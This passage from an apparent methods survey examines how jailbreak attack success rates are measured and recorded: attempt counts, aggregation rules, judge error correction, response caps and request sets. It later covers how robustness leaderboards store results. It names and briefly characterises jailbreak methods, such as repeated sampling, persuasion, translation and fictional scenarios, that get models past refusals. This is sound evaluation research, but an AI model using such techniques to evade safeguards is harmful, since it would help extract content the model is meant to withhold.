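$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p = 1%, this comes to 1% for one attempt, about 40% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from the published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 mentioned earlier. The new method, Generation Exploitation, varies only the decoding settings, not the request. Its designers sampled eight responses from Llama 2 13B Chat under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The older method, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The same designers ran GCG for 500 steps but sampled a single response, using the final string.

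If all requests were equally hard, a success probability of only 0.56% per response would produce the 0.89. The two scores therefore can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate strings worked.

When they reran the new method, requests were far from equally hard, and an extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose two models both have a single-response ASR of 20%. Against one of them, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Against the other, every request succeeds 20% of the time. After 49 attempts the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second model's is above 99.99%. For a list of requests with different values of p, the formula becomes an average:

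$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^K\big]$$

The average probability that a single attempt succeeds doesn't determine the attack success rate (ASR) over K attempts, so nobody can convert a single-response ASR into a K-attempt ASR. The conversion requires the number of successes and attempts for each request.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes how to make such a forecast. Researchers make a few attempts at each request, count the successes, and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1 with two parameters a and b. The expected ASR after N attempts is then:

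$$\mathrm{ASR}_N = 1-\frac{\mathrm{B}(a,\,b+N)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)}$$

where B is the Beta function. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average success probability is 1%, and the ASR after 100 attempts is about 22%. If every request had exactly 1%, it would be 63%. The forecast depends heavily on the curve, though. Ten failures in a row are unsurprising for a request with p = 0 and for one with p = 0.5%, but after 392 attempts their chances of success are 0% and 86%.

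*The Great Pretender* counts a goal as a success only if all k attempts succeed. If p is the chance that a single attempt on a goal succeeds, the expected ASR is E[p^k]. As k grows, this falls towards the share of goals on which the attack never fails. With ten attempts, a goal with p = 50% has a 99.9% chance of counting as a success under the "at least one" rule and a 0.1% chance under the "all" rule. The "at least one" rule suits an attacker who needs a harmful answer only once, while the "all" rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether an attack works reliably. A record must state which rule was used, because "ASR, 10 attempts" could mean either.

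An attack that gets repeated attempts should also be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. A large evaluation by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but sent the unmodified requests only once as a baseline. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at temperature 2.0, and got 0.83, while many of the jailbreaks had scored below 0.6. The 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges, so the gap between them means little, but the result suggests much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from the extra attempts.

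### Best, average or any

A record must define its rule as well as name it, because papers use the same name for different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means at least one success per goal in one paper and the ASR of the single best prompt template across all goals in another. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 510 harmful requests with a standard test procedure, defines ASR for each request as the share of the attack's prompts that succeed, instead of counting successful goals. Other researchers use HarmBench's requests with an "at least one" rule, so "ASR on HarmBench" can refer to either quantity.

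Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much such definitions can differ. They ran two attacks, each in many configurations, on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they varied the instructions to the rewriting model and the number of rounds. For bijection learning, which teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in it, they varied the code and the number of examples.

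| Attack and target | Configurations | Average ASR | Best single configuration | Success in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Most papers would report only the "best" column. Maple and colleagues want all three, plus the result for each configuration. The per-configuration results are the most valuable because each summary has a weakness. The average depends on which configurations someone chose to include, and bijection learning's average is low partly because many of its settings rarely work. Picking the best configuration on the same 100 requests favours any that got lucky on them. The last column doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of making 9 or 36 attempts instead of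 one. With the outcome for each request and configuration, readers can compute whichever summary they need.

### Counting the attacker's resources

Attacks also differ in how quickly they succeed. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model and plotted ASR against that number. A call is one generated response, even if several arrive in a single batch. These are the results for two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B:

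| Attack | ASR after 5 calls | ASR after 100 calls | Average calls used, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, where a second model improves the prompts | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N, which tries random variations | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

TAP is better for an attacker who can make five calls, and Best-of-N is better for one who can make a hundred. A record with only the final ASR would make Best-of-N look like the stronger attack. The average number of calls depends on the call limit, because He and colleagues count a failed goal as using the whole budget. Changing the limit would change the average even if the attack behaved the same way up to that point.

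He et al. chose to count calls to the target because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them. The number of calls also matters in practice because providers limit how fast customers may send requests and can suspend accounts that send harmful ones. But calls to the target don't account for all of an attack's work. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and embeds them in scenarios, succeeded on 98.7% of goals on average with only 3.9 calls, partly by calling its own rewriting model many times before contacting the target. He et al. therefore count calls to the attacker's model separately. Adding both into one figure for total computation would hide the difference, and nobody outside the provider knows how much computation a closed model uses.

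### Judges that make mistakes

All of this assumes that the judge is right. Two rates describe how often it is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. A response can enter the ASR in either way. If the attack really succeeds with probability α and gets one attempt per goal, the expected score is:

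$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

This formula is behind the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues of two equally safe systems with different scores. The TPR and FPR below follow from the other figures they give:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
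| Share of correct verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

False positives distort the measured attack success rate most when a model resists nearly all attacks. With system B's judge, a model with a true rate of 5% would score 33%, and a model with a true rate of 0% would score 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with these error rates overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any rate above it.

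Judges' error rates also differ between models in real tests. In tests of one attack, judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but this rarely happened with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave the attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. Which of the two models appeared safer therefore depended on the judge.

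### Correcting for the judge

If TPR and FPR are known, solving the equation for α gives a corrected rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, both correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from a screening test that makes mistakes.

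The formula only works if TPR exceeds FPR, which means the judge does better than chance. It also requires people to label a sample of responses, because that is the only way to learn the two rates. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty from both this sample and the test itself. With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a raw score of 0.3, it takes about 200 labelled responses to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The corrected rate can be negative. With the same judge, a raw score of 0.2 gives −0.17, which suggests that the FPR is lower on these responses than on the labelled ones. The negative value is worth storing even if the reported rate is rounded up to zero.

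Labelling is expensive, and measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model would reduce it. Lee and colleagues prove that this is safe if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is really a success. That condition fails in the example above. Applying system A's rates to system B gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73, which makes the comparison worse, because the systems now appear 23 points apart instead of 14.

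Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real data. Two models answered biology questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known, and two other models judged the answers. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of that difference:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
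|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| No correction | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++ | +0.149 | +0.137 |

The shared correction gives the difference the wrong sign, and its 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Separate error rates remove most of the bias, but the interval for Mistral Large, from −0.635 to +0.528, is too wide to be useful. The PPI++ method starts from the human labels for each model and relies less on the judge if the judge is poor. It gets the sign right but makes the difference about three times too large.

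The cause is the denominator, TPR − FPR, which magnifies any mistake in the error rates as it shrinks. For Gemma 3's answers, it was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Those answers were to exam questions, so the errors may differ in size for attacks, but a small denominator would still magnify them. Fiedler recommends publishing TPR, FPR and their confidence intervals separately for each model, along with the size of the labelled sample, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend separate figures for each attack.

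### Errors add up over attempts

The correction above applies to one response per goal. If the judge checks K responses and one positive verdict is enough to count the goal as achieved, it has K chances to give a false positive. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts even if every response was harmless. With 392 attempts, it would count 98%. Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent. Generation Exploitation reduced the risk by using one model to choose the response and another to judge it, but both were trained in the same way, so they may make the same mistakes.

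A record must therefore give the judge's error rates under the same aggregation rule as the ASR. A judge tested on single responses may be accurate enough for a single-response ASR but far too inaccurate for a best-of-100 ASR.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges do much worse on attacked models than their designers' own tests suggest. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that their HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of responses, compared with 69.9% for a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The 2026 paper tested this classifier and three other judges against 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under several attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of request.

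The audit probably understates the judges' accuracy in everyday use. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right. The labels also can't show how many real successes that first judge missed. The audit corrects ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. This removes false positives but doesn't add back missed successes, so it can only lower a score. Still, the audit found that Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited especially from false positives, as expected from so many attempts.

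### Response length

A judge's verdict on an answer can depend on where the test cuts the answer off. Researchers usually cap the response at a number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Mazeika and colleagues found that the cap can change the ASR by up to 30% if the judge looks for refusal phrases. Earlier papers had no standard cap, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons across them practically meaningless and fixed the cap at 512 tokens for HarmBench.

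Such a judge counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. If the model always gives the same answer, a higher cap only adds text to the end, which can introduce a refusal phrase but can't remove one, so the ASR can only fall or stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues regard this as a fault in the judge, since extra words at the end rarely make a harmful answer harmless.

If the cap on output length cuts off an answer before the harmful part begins, a judge that looks for harmful content receives only the introduction and records a failure. A record therefore needs the cap, and it should also state whether any reasoning the model writes before its answer counts towards it.

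### Requests that aren't harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is a poor measure of a harm that the list of goals doesn't represent. Chu and colleagues designed their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major providers, with ten requests for each of 16 categories. They reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the Political Activities category, at a rate above 0.80, although OpenAI explicitly prohibits such activities.

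Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They concluded that the policy clearly prohibited answering one request and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do something, such as produce a large number of campaign posts, without any details of the campaign. Replying with a request for those details breaks no rule. The Adult Content category included a question about tips for using adult dating apps.

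This could explain why unmodified requests succeeded at rates of 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. A high score there may mean only that the model answers legitimate questions. The review is limited because it covers ten requests in detail and its borderline cases depend on how broadly one reads the policy's ban on "facilitating" political campaigning. That dependence is also a reason to store the policy with the result. OpenAI has changed its policy several times, so an answer that broke the rules in one year may be acceptable in another.

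When Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, they removed or rewrote requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as asking for an encryption function, which could serve security software or ransomware. They also checked whether a chatbot's help would add anything to a web search. One of them spent ten minutes searching for answers to 20 requests from each of several lists, and found answers to 50% of the sampled requests from AdvBench, an older list, 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, and none of those from HarmBench that come with their own background material. One person's search for 20 requests per list is a rough measure, but a success on AdvBench clearly doesn't imply the same danger as a success on those HarmBench requests.

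Success rates for different kinds of harm are hard to compare for a similar reason. If a model has a higher ASR on adult content than on crime, the adult-content requests may simply be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets of requests were samples of what real users ask, comparing the rates would show which kind of harm occurs more often in practice, though not that the model is inherently weaker in one area.

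The record should also list the requests that researchers used to develop the attack. An attack tuned on the test requests can score higher than it would on new ones. HarmBench reserves 100 of its requests for development and the other 410 for testing.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested several of these effects in one experiment, published in October 2026. They ran eight attacks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with 50 requests from AdvBench, and assessed the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier, taken from the work on Generation Exploitation, scored how harmful a response looked. The third judge was the model Qwen3-30B, following the instructions of a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT. These are the results for three of the attacks, over 150 combinations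 of request and model:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, but the least successful according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help the attacker.

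Qwen3 counted far more successes than the classifier for the other two attacks, so it isn't simply the strictest judge. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success, and two judges can both be right under their own definitions. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to comply, even if the resulting code doesn't work, while StrongREJECT requires an answer that is specific and convincing.

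Nobody checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first when the same model judged the results. An attack can benefit from sharing a model with its judge, though this ranking might be a coincidence. It's also unclear which candidate responses each judge received.

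Details of the scoring can matter as well. StrongREJECT rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) an answer is, each from 1 to 5, and sets r = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The experiment counts a response as a success if its score z is above 0.5. A response rated 3 on both ratings scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If the sum of the ratings were simply divided by 10, without the rescaling, the same response would score 0.6 and pass. Nguyen and colleagues mention that the thesis behind their paper omits the rescaling from its equation, and that the code still needs checking. If the raw ratings were on file, anyone could check whether the rescaling was applied.

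A follow-up experiment on Vicuna changed the attempts and kept the Qwen3 judge:

| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | 5 searches, up to 5 rounds each | 64% | 1 search, up to 5 rounds | 16% |
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |

Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit when both attacks had at most five responses per goal. That limit is fairer than 25 responses against one, but rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses. The attacks also still use unequal amounts of compute, because rewriting makes extra calls to revise its prompts.

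In the last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated it at about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

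This supports requiring a baseline with the same number of attempts as the attack, but it also casts doubt on the earlier baseline of 0.83. Chouldechova and colleagues used a classifier from the same source as the one that gave the 80% figure here, and they sampled at a much higher temperature, which tends to produce more incoherent text. If their classifier overcounted successes as much as this one did, the real figure would be well below 0.83.

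These are small, older models, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete experiment, so they claim no statistical significance. The 50 requests also overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than 50 distinct requests would. At least three ask how to hack into a government database. Still, the gaps between judges are far too large to dismiss. The average over attacks also depends on whether the unmodified requests count as an attack. For keyword matching, it is 68.3% for the eight attacks and 62.1% with the unmodified requests as a ninth.

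### The fields

These cases need the following fields in addition to the model version, decoding settings and date. Several also appear in the longer list that Nguyen and colleagues propose as a minimum record.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | the written definition: no refusal, an attempt to comply, useful help or a policy violation; for a policy, its version |
| Goals | text and ID of each request, source, category and selection rule |
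| Development data | the requests used to build or tune the attack |
| Unit and weighting | whether the score counts goals or responses, and what any average includes |
| Aggregation rule | at least one success, all successes, best configuration or average |
| Attempt limit | responses per goal, number of separate searches and stopping rule |
| Resources used | calls to the target, the attacker's model and the judge, counted separately |
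| Configurations | every variant tried, with its outcome for each goal |
| Response length | maximum number of tokens, and whether reasoning counts towards it |
| Response selection | the model or rule that chose which responses the judge saw |
| Judge | version, instructions, decoding settings, raw ratings, rescaling, threshold and treatment of unreadable verdicts |
| Judge's role in the attack | whether the same model wrote prompts or guided the search |
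| Judge's errors | TPR and FPR for each model and attack, with the number of human labels and the way researchers chose the sample |
| Correction | raw and corrected ASR, the method, and whether models shared error rates |
| Baseline | result for unmodified requests with one attempt and with the attack's full number of attempts |
| Repeated runs | results of each complete run of the experiment |
| Attempts | every prompt, response and verdict, in order |

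## How do existing collections store and index robustness results?

A field prevents mistakes only if people see it when they look up a result. Some public collections make ε part of the key, some keep it in a separate file that readers have to open, and others mention it in a note that is lost when someone copies the table. Following one lookup through each shows which mistakes are still possible.

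### Finding a network in RobustBench

RobustBench, the leaderboard of image classifiers run by Croce and colleagues, comes with a software package that downloads the networks. Users request a network by name, dataset and threat model. For example, requesting `Carmon2019Unlabeled`, `cifar10`, `Linf` returns a network with 59.53% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

All three parts are necessary because a name alone can refer to several networks. A name normally consists of an author, a year and the first word of a title, sometimes with a suffix. These are the results listed under `Engstrom2019Robustness`:

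| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 69.24% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 29.22% |

The threat-model part can still mislead, because it only identifies the list that a network belongs to, and users can test the network however they like. In one example, Croce and colleagues load several networks from the `Linf` list and test them on foggy images. The Carmon network classifies 31.1% correctly, while a network with ordinary training classifies 74.4% correctly. Anyone who stored the 31.1% under the three parts of the request would identify the right network but wrongly label the fog test as an `Linf` test.

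A network can also have more than one name. `Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16_cutmix_extra` refers to one network in the ℓ∞ list and another in the ℓ2 list. Both networks also appear in the list for common corruptions, where the suffixes `_Linf` and `_L2` distinguish them. The ℓ2 network has 82.32% robust accuracy in the ℓ2 list and 88.23% in the corruption list. A program that matches results by exact name would miss that these two results belong to the same network.

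The lookup doesn't include ε because each list has a single fixed budget. This keeps different budgets out of the same ranking, which is probably the design's main strength. The drawback is that a network's result at a second budget has no obvious place. The package saves each record under the dataset, the threat model and the network's name, so a network's CIFAR-10 result at 4/255 would get the same file path as its result at 8/255.

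RobustBench also makes it hard to mistakenly apply ε after normalisation. If a network needs normalised images, it normalises them as its first step, so the attack program only handles pixel values between 0 and 1.

### The file behind a leaderboard row

For each entry, the package keeps a small text file in JSON, a common format that pairs field names with values. Croce and colleagues show this one for the network `Rice2020Overfitting`:

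| Field | Value | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 85.34 | the program |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 53.42 | the program |
| Accuracy reported in the paper | 58 | a person |
| ε | 8/255 | a person |
| Dataset | cifar10 | a person |
| Architecture | WideResNet-34-20 | a person |
| Additional training data | false | a person |
| Forward passes per prediction | 1 | a person |
| Title, authors, venue and link | details of the paper | a person |

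Storing the paper's own figure is a good idea. It shows at once that AutoAttack brought the accuracy down by more than four points.

Requiring a person to type in ε is less sensible, because the program has just run an attack with a particular ε and could copy it into the file. The sample command for ImageNet in the instructions passes a budget of 8/255, but the ImageNet leaderboard uses 4/255. Someone who copied the command and then typed "4/255" into the file would store a score measured at twice the stated budget, and the network would look weaker than it is. Croce and colleagues rerun the evaluation of submitted networks themselves, which should expose this mistake, but they need the weights to do it.

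The sample file also has no field for the number of test images. In a demonstration on just 50 images, two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced the Carmon network's accuracy to 52.0%. The full AutoAttack score is 59.53%, so half of the attacks appear to do more damage than all of them. The explanation is the small sample. With 50 images, the standard error of such a percentage is about 7 points:

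$$\sqrt{\frac{0.595 \times 0.405}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

AutoAttack also prints the largest change it made to any pixel value, which was 0.03137 (8/255) in the demonstration. The sample file doesn't include this value, although the same kind of measurement exposed the faulty attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

The file also doesn't record which software versions each run used. The top two ImageNet networks have 59.68% and 59.56% robust accuracy, a gap of six images out of 5,000. In the case described earlier, different library versions changed ordinary accuracy by more than that.

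The package has an automatic test that compares each network's ordinary accuracy on 10,000 images with the stored value. This would probably catch a swapped or damaged weights file, but it can't catch a wrong ε, because ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on ε.

### Columns and footnotes

The RobustBench website shows why an important fact needs its own column. In late 2020 it had a single column for robust accuracy. For five CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, that column listed the figure from the network's own paper, which was slightly lower than the AutoAttack result, and the AutoAttack result appeared only in a note. The ranking therefore mixed the two kinds of score.

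By 2021 the website had separate columns for the AutoAttack result and the best-known accuracy, along with the extra-data mark and the reliability flag. Visitors can search the entries by title, architecture or venue.

The list in the package's documentation has fewer columns. It gives one robust accuracy per network and omits the extra-data mark and the flag. For the network that led in 2021, the accuracy listed is the best-known one, not the AutoAttack result. The two barely differ for that network, but they were 11 points apart for the k-winners-take-all defence. Some networks trained on additional data have "extra" in their names, but the Carmon network, which also used such data, does not.

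The notes about entries that used 0.031 instead of 8/255 were also lost when the list was copied into the package. The package's list keeps the three closely ranked networks discussed earlier in the same order, under a heading that gives the budget as 8/255, so its readers get no warning that the ranking is doubtful.

Bibliographic details can become inconsistent in the same way. Two CIFAR-10 lists include the network `Addepalli2021Towards_WRN34` but give different titles for its paper. One title begins with "Towards" and the other with "Scaling", apparently because the paper was renamed. The network's name still contains the old first word. Each list has its own record of the paper, so somebody has to correct each record separately.

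### New, unverified and corrected entries

To enter the leaderboard, a defence must have a public paper, gradients that are generally non-zero, and predictions that involve no randomness and don't each require an optimisation procedure. Its designers must also share the weights with Croce and colleagues, but need not make them public. If they have run AutoAttack themselves but haven't yet shared the weights, the entry can appear temporarily as "unverified". Croce and colleagues may remove it if they never receive the weights.

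The label separates scores that the organisers measured from scores that they took on trust. Outsiders can check some of the verified entries more fully than others. In 2021, the networks for only 39 of the 63 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ were available for download, so readers had to rely on the organisers for the other 24.

Downloadable weights make up for many of the missing fields, since anyone can rerun the test with known settings. But this is slow. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. If the collection stored the outcome for each image, readers could answer many questions without running new attacks. RobustBench does publish a breakdown by type and severity for common corruptions.

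Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit a lower score through a form, so the best-known accuracy doesn't depend on AutoAttack alone. RobustML, an older collection, relied entirely on such submissions and ran no standard attack of its own. It recorded what each defence's designers claimed and any outside attempts to refute it. Croce and colleagues say that RobustML no longer gives a full picture of the field because people didn't submit evaluations often enough. Unless a collection also shows how many people have tried to refute a claim, an untested claim can look like one that has withstood many attacks.

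Corrections are harder to track. Until May 2022, RobustBench's corruption test for ImageNet enlarged each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped it to 224 by 224, although the images were already 224 by 224. Fixing this swapped the top two entries. The organisers announced the change on the project's front page, but the sample record doesn't include the date or version of the evaluation. Scores copied in April and June 2022 could therefore differ for the same network, dataset and threat model, with nothing in the record to explain why.

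The list in version 1.1.1 of the package also has no entries from after 2024. It has 76 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, including one with ordinary training, and the best has 73.71% robust accuracy. In 2026, the list is still a convenient source of networks to test attacks on, but its top result may no longer be the record.

### A database of 6,466 architectures

Jung and colleagues tested every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201 on three datasets, for a total of 19,398 trained networks. NAS-Bench-201 already numbers its architectures, so nobody has to invent names for the networks.

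Many of the catalogue's 15,625 numbered designs duplicate other designs, because two of the possible operations, "pass the data on unchanged" and "drop this connection", allow different diagrams to describe the same computation. Jung and colleagues tested one design from each group of equivalents, and the metadata file `meta.json` maps every other number in the group to the tested design.

The results are in one folder per dataset, with one file for each combination of test and measurement. The tests are:

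- no attack
- the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues
- PGD
- Auto-PGD
- Square Attack
- 15 common corruptions, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only

The measurements are accuracy, confidence, and a table that shows how often the network mistook each class for each other class.

Suppose a reader wants the accuracy of architecture 1832 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 1/255:

1. In `meta.json`, look up 1832. It points to architecture 309.
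2. Open `pgd_accuracy.json` in the CIFAR-10 folder.
3. Go through its nested levels, which are the dataset, the attack, the measurement and then the architecture number, 309.
4. This gives a list of accuracies. Return to `meta.json` and find the position of 1/255 among the budgets for PGD, which is third.
5. Read the third accuracy in the list.

The dataset and attack appear inside the file as well as in its path, so a renamed or misplaced file can still be identified. The pointers link different numbers for the same design to the same result. Without them, someone who analysed all 15,625 numbers would count some designs many times.

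Using the pointer means assuming that a result measured on the weights of 309 also holds for 1832. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, by Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), describes the outcomes of equivalent designs as similar, with differences only for numerical reasons. The substitution is therefore reasonable for research on architectures, but it would be a mistake for a claim about one particular set of weights.

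A shared catalogue also makes it easy to combine collections. Lukasik and colleagues tested whether quick measurements on an untrained network can predict how robust it will be after training. They took most of those measurements from one database and the accuracies under attack from Jung and colleagues, and matched them by architecture, so they didn't have to train or attack all the networks themselves. On CIFAR-10, their model explained 97% of the variance in ordinary accuracy but only 65% of the variance in accuracy under PGD.

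However, results listed under the same architecture number may have been measured under different conditions. The database with the quick measurements used accuracy on validation images, while Jung and colleagues used test images. Lukasik and colleagues noticed this and used the test accuracies. The architecture number also doesn't identify the training regime.

### The seventh number in the list

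The weak point is the step where the reader counts positions. For architecture 0 on CIFAR-10, the PGD file contains these accuracies:

0.812, 0.582, 0.295, 0.034, 0.002, 0.0, 0.0

Nothing in the list shows which ε belongs to which number. The budgets are in `meta.json`, and they aren't the same for every attack:

| Position | Single-step attack | PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1/255 | 0.1/255 |
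| 2 | 0.5/255 | 0.5/255 |
| 3 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| 4 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| 5 | 3/255 | 3/255 |
| 6 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 7 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
| 8 | 6/255 | none |
| 9 | 7/255 | none |
| 10 | 8/255 | none |
| 11 | 255/255 | none |

Suppose a researcher writes a program for the PGD results that reads the seventh number as the accuracy at 8/255. The program also runs without error on the single-step results, because they have a seventh number too, but that number is the accuracy at 5/255. The network will usually look more robust to the single-step attack at 8/255 than it is, and the gap between the two attacks will look too large.

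The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because a program written for the single-step attack would look for 8/255 in the tenth position. The PGD list has only seven entries, so most programs would stop with an error. Taking the last number in each list as the result for "the largest budget" is more dangerous, because that number is for a budget of 8/255 in the PGD list and 255/255 in the single-step list. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker change a pixel from black to white.

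The table of attack settings in Jung and colleagues' paper makes the mistake a little more likely, because it disagrees with the metadata. For PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, the table lists an eighth budget of 255/255. The sample list for PGD has seven accuracies, which matches the metadata. The extra budget comes last, so a program that paired the table's budgets with the accuracies in order would still label all seven correctly. If the extra budget had come in the middle, every later accuracy would have got the wrong ε.

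There is no sign that this has made a published result wrong. Lukasik and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 in their prediction experiments, which is third in the order for all four attacks, so they would have read the right numbers even without checking the metadata. Someone using 8/255 without checking could read the wrong ones.

Simple checks on the numbers would miss many such errors. Accuracy should normally fall as ε grows, so a program could flag lists in which it rises, but this wouldn't catch a swap of architecture 0's results at 4/255 and 8/255, which are both zero. Each accuracy can also be recalculated from its confusion matrix, but that wouldn't help here because both files list their results in the same order.

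The remedy is to store each accuracy together with its ε:

| Stored by position | Stored by budget |
|---|---|
| third value: 0.295 | "1/255": 0.295 |
| fourth value: 0.034 | "2/255": 0.034 |
| seventh value: 0.0 | "8/255": 0.0 |

This takes slightly more space, but a request for a budget that nobody tested produces an error instead of a result for a different budget. The budgets should be text such as "8/255", because two programs might round the fraction to different decimals.

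Other attack settings are stored even further from the results. The metadata file covers architectures and budgets, but step sizes and step counts are in the paper. For PGD, the paper lists 40 steps with a step size of 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033, without a unit. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, that would be about 8.5/255, which is larger than any of the seven PGD budgets. The step size is more likely a fraction of ε. With a budget of 8/255, each step would then be about 0.27/255, and 40 steps could add up to about a third more than the full budget. Anyone repeating the attack has to guess which reading is right.

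### Stored prompts in JailbreakBench

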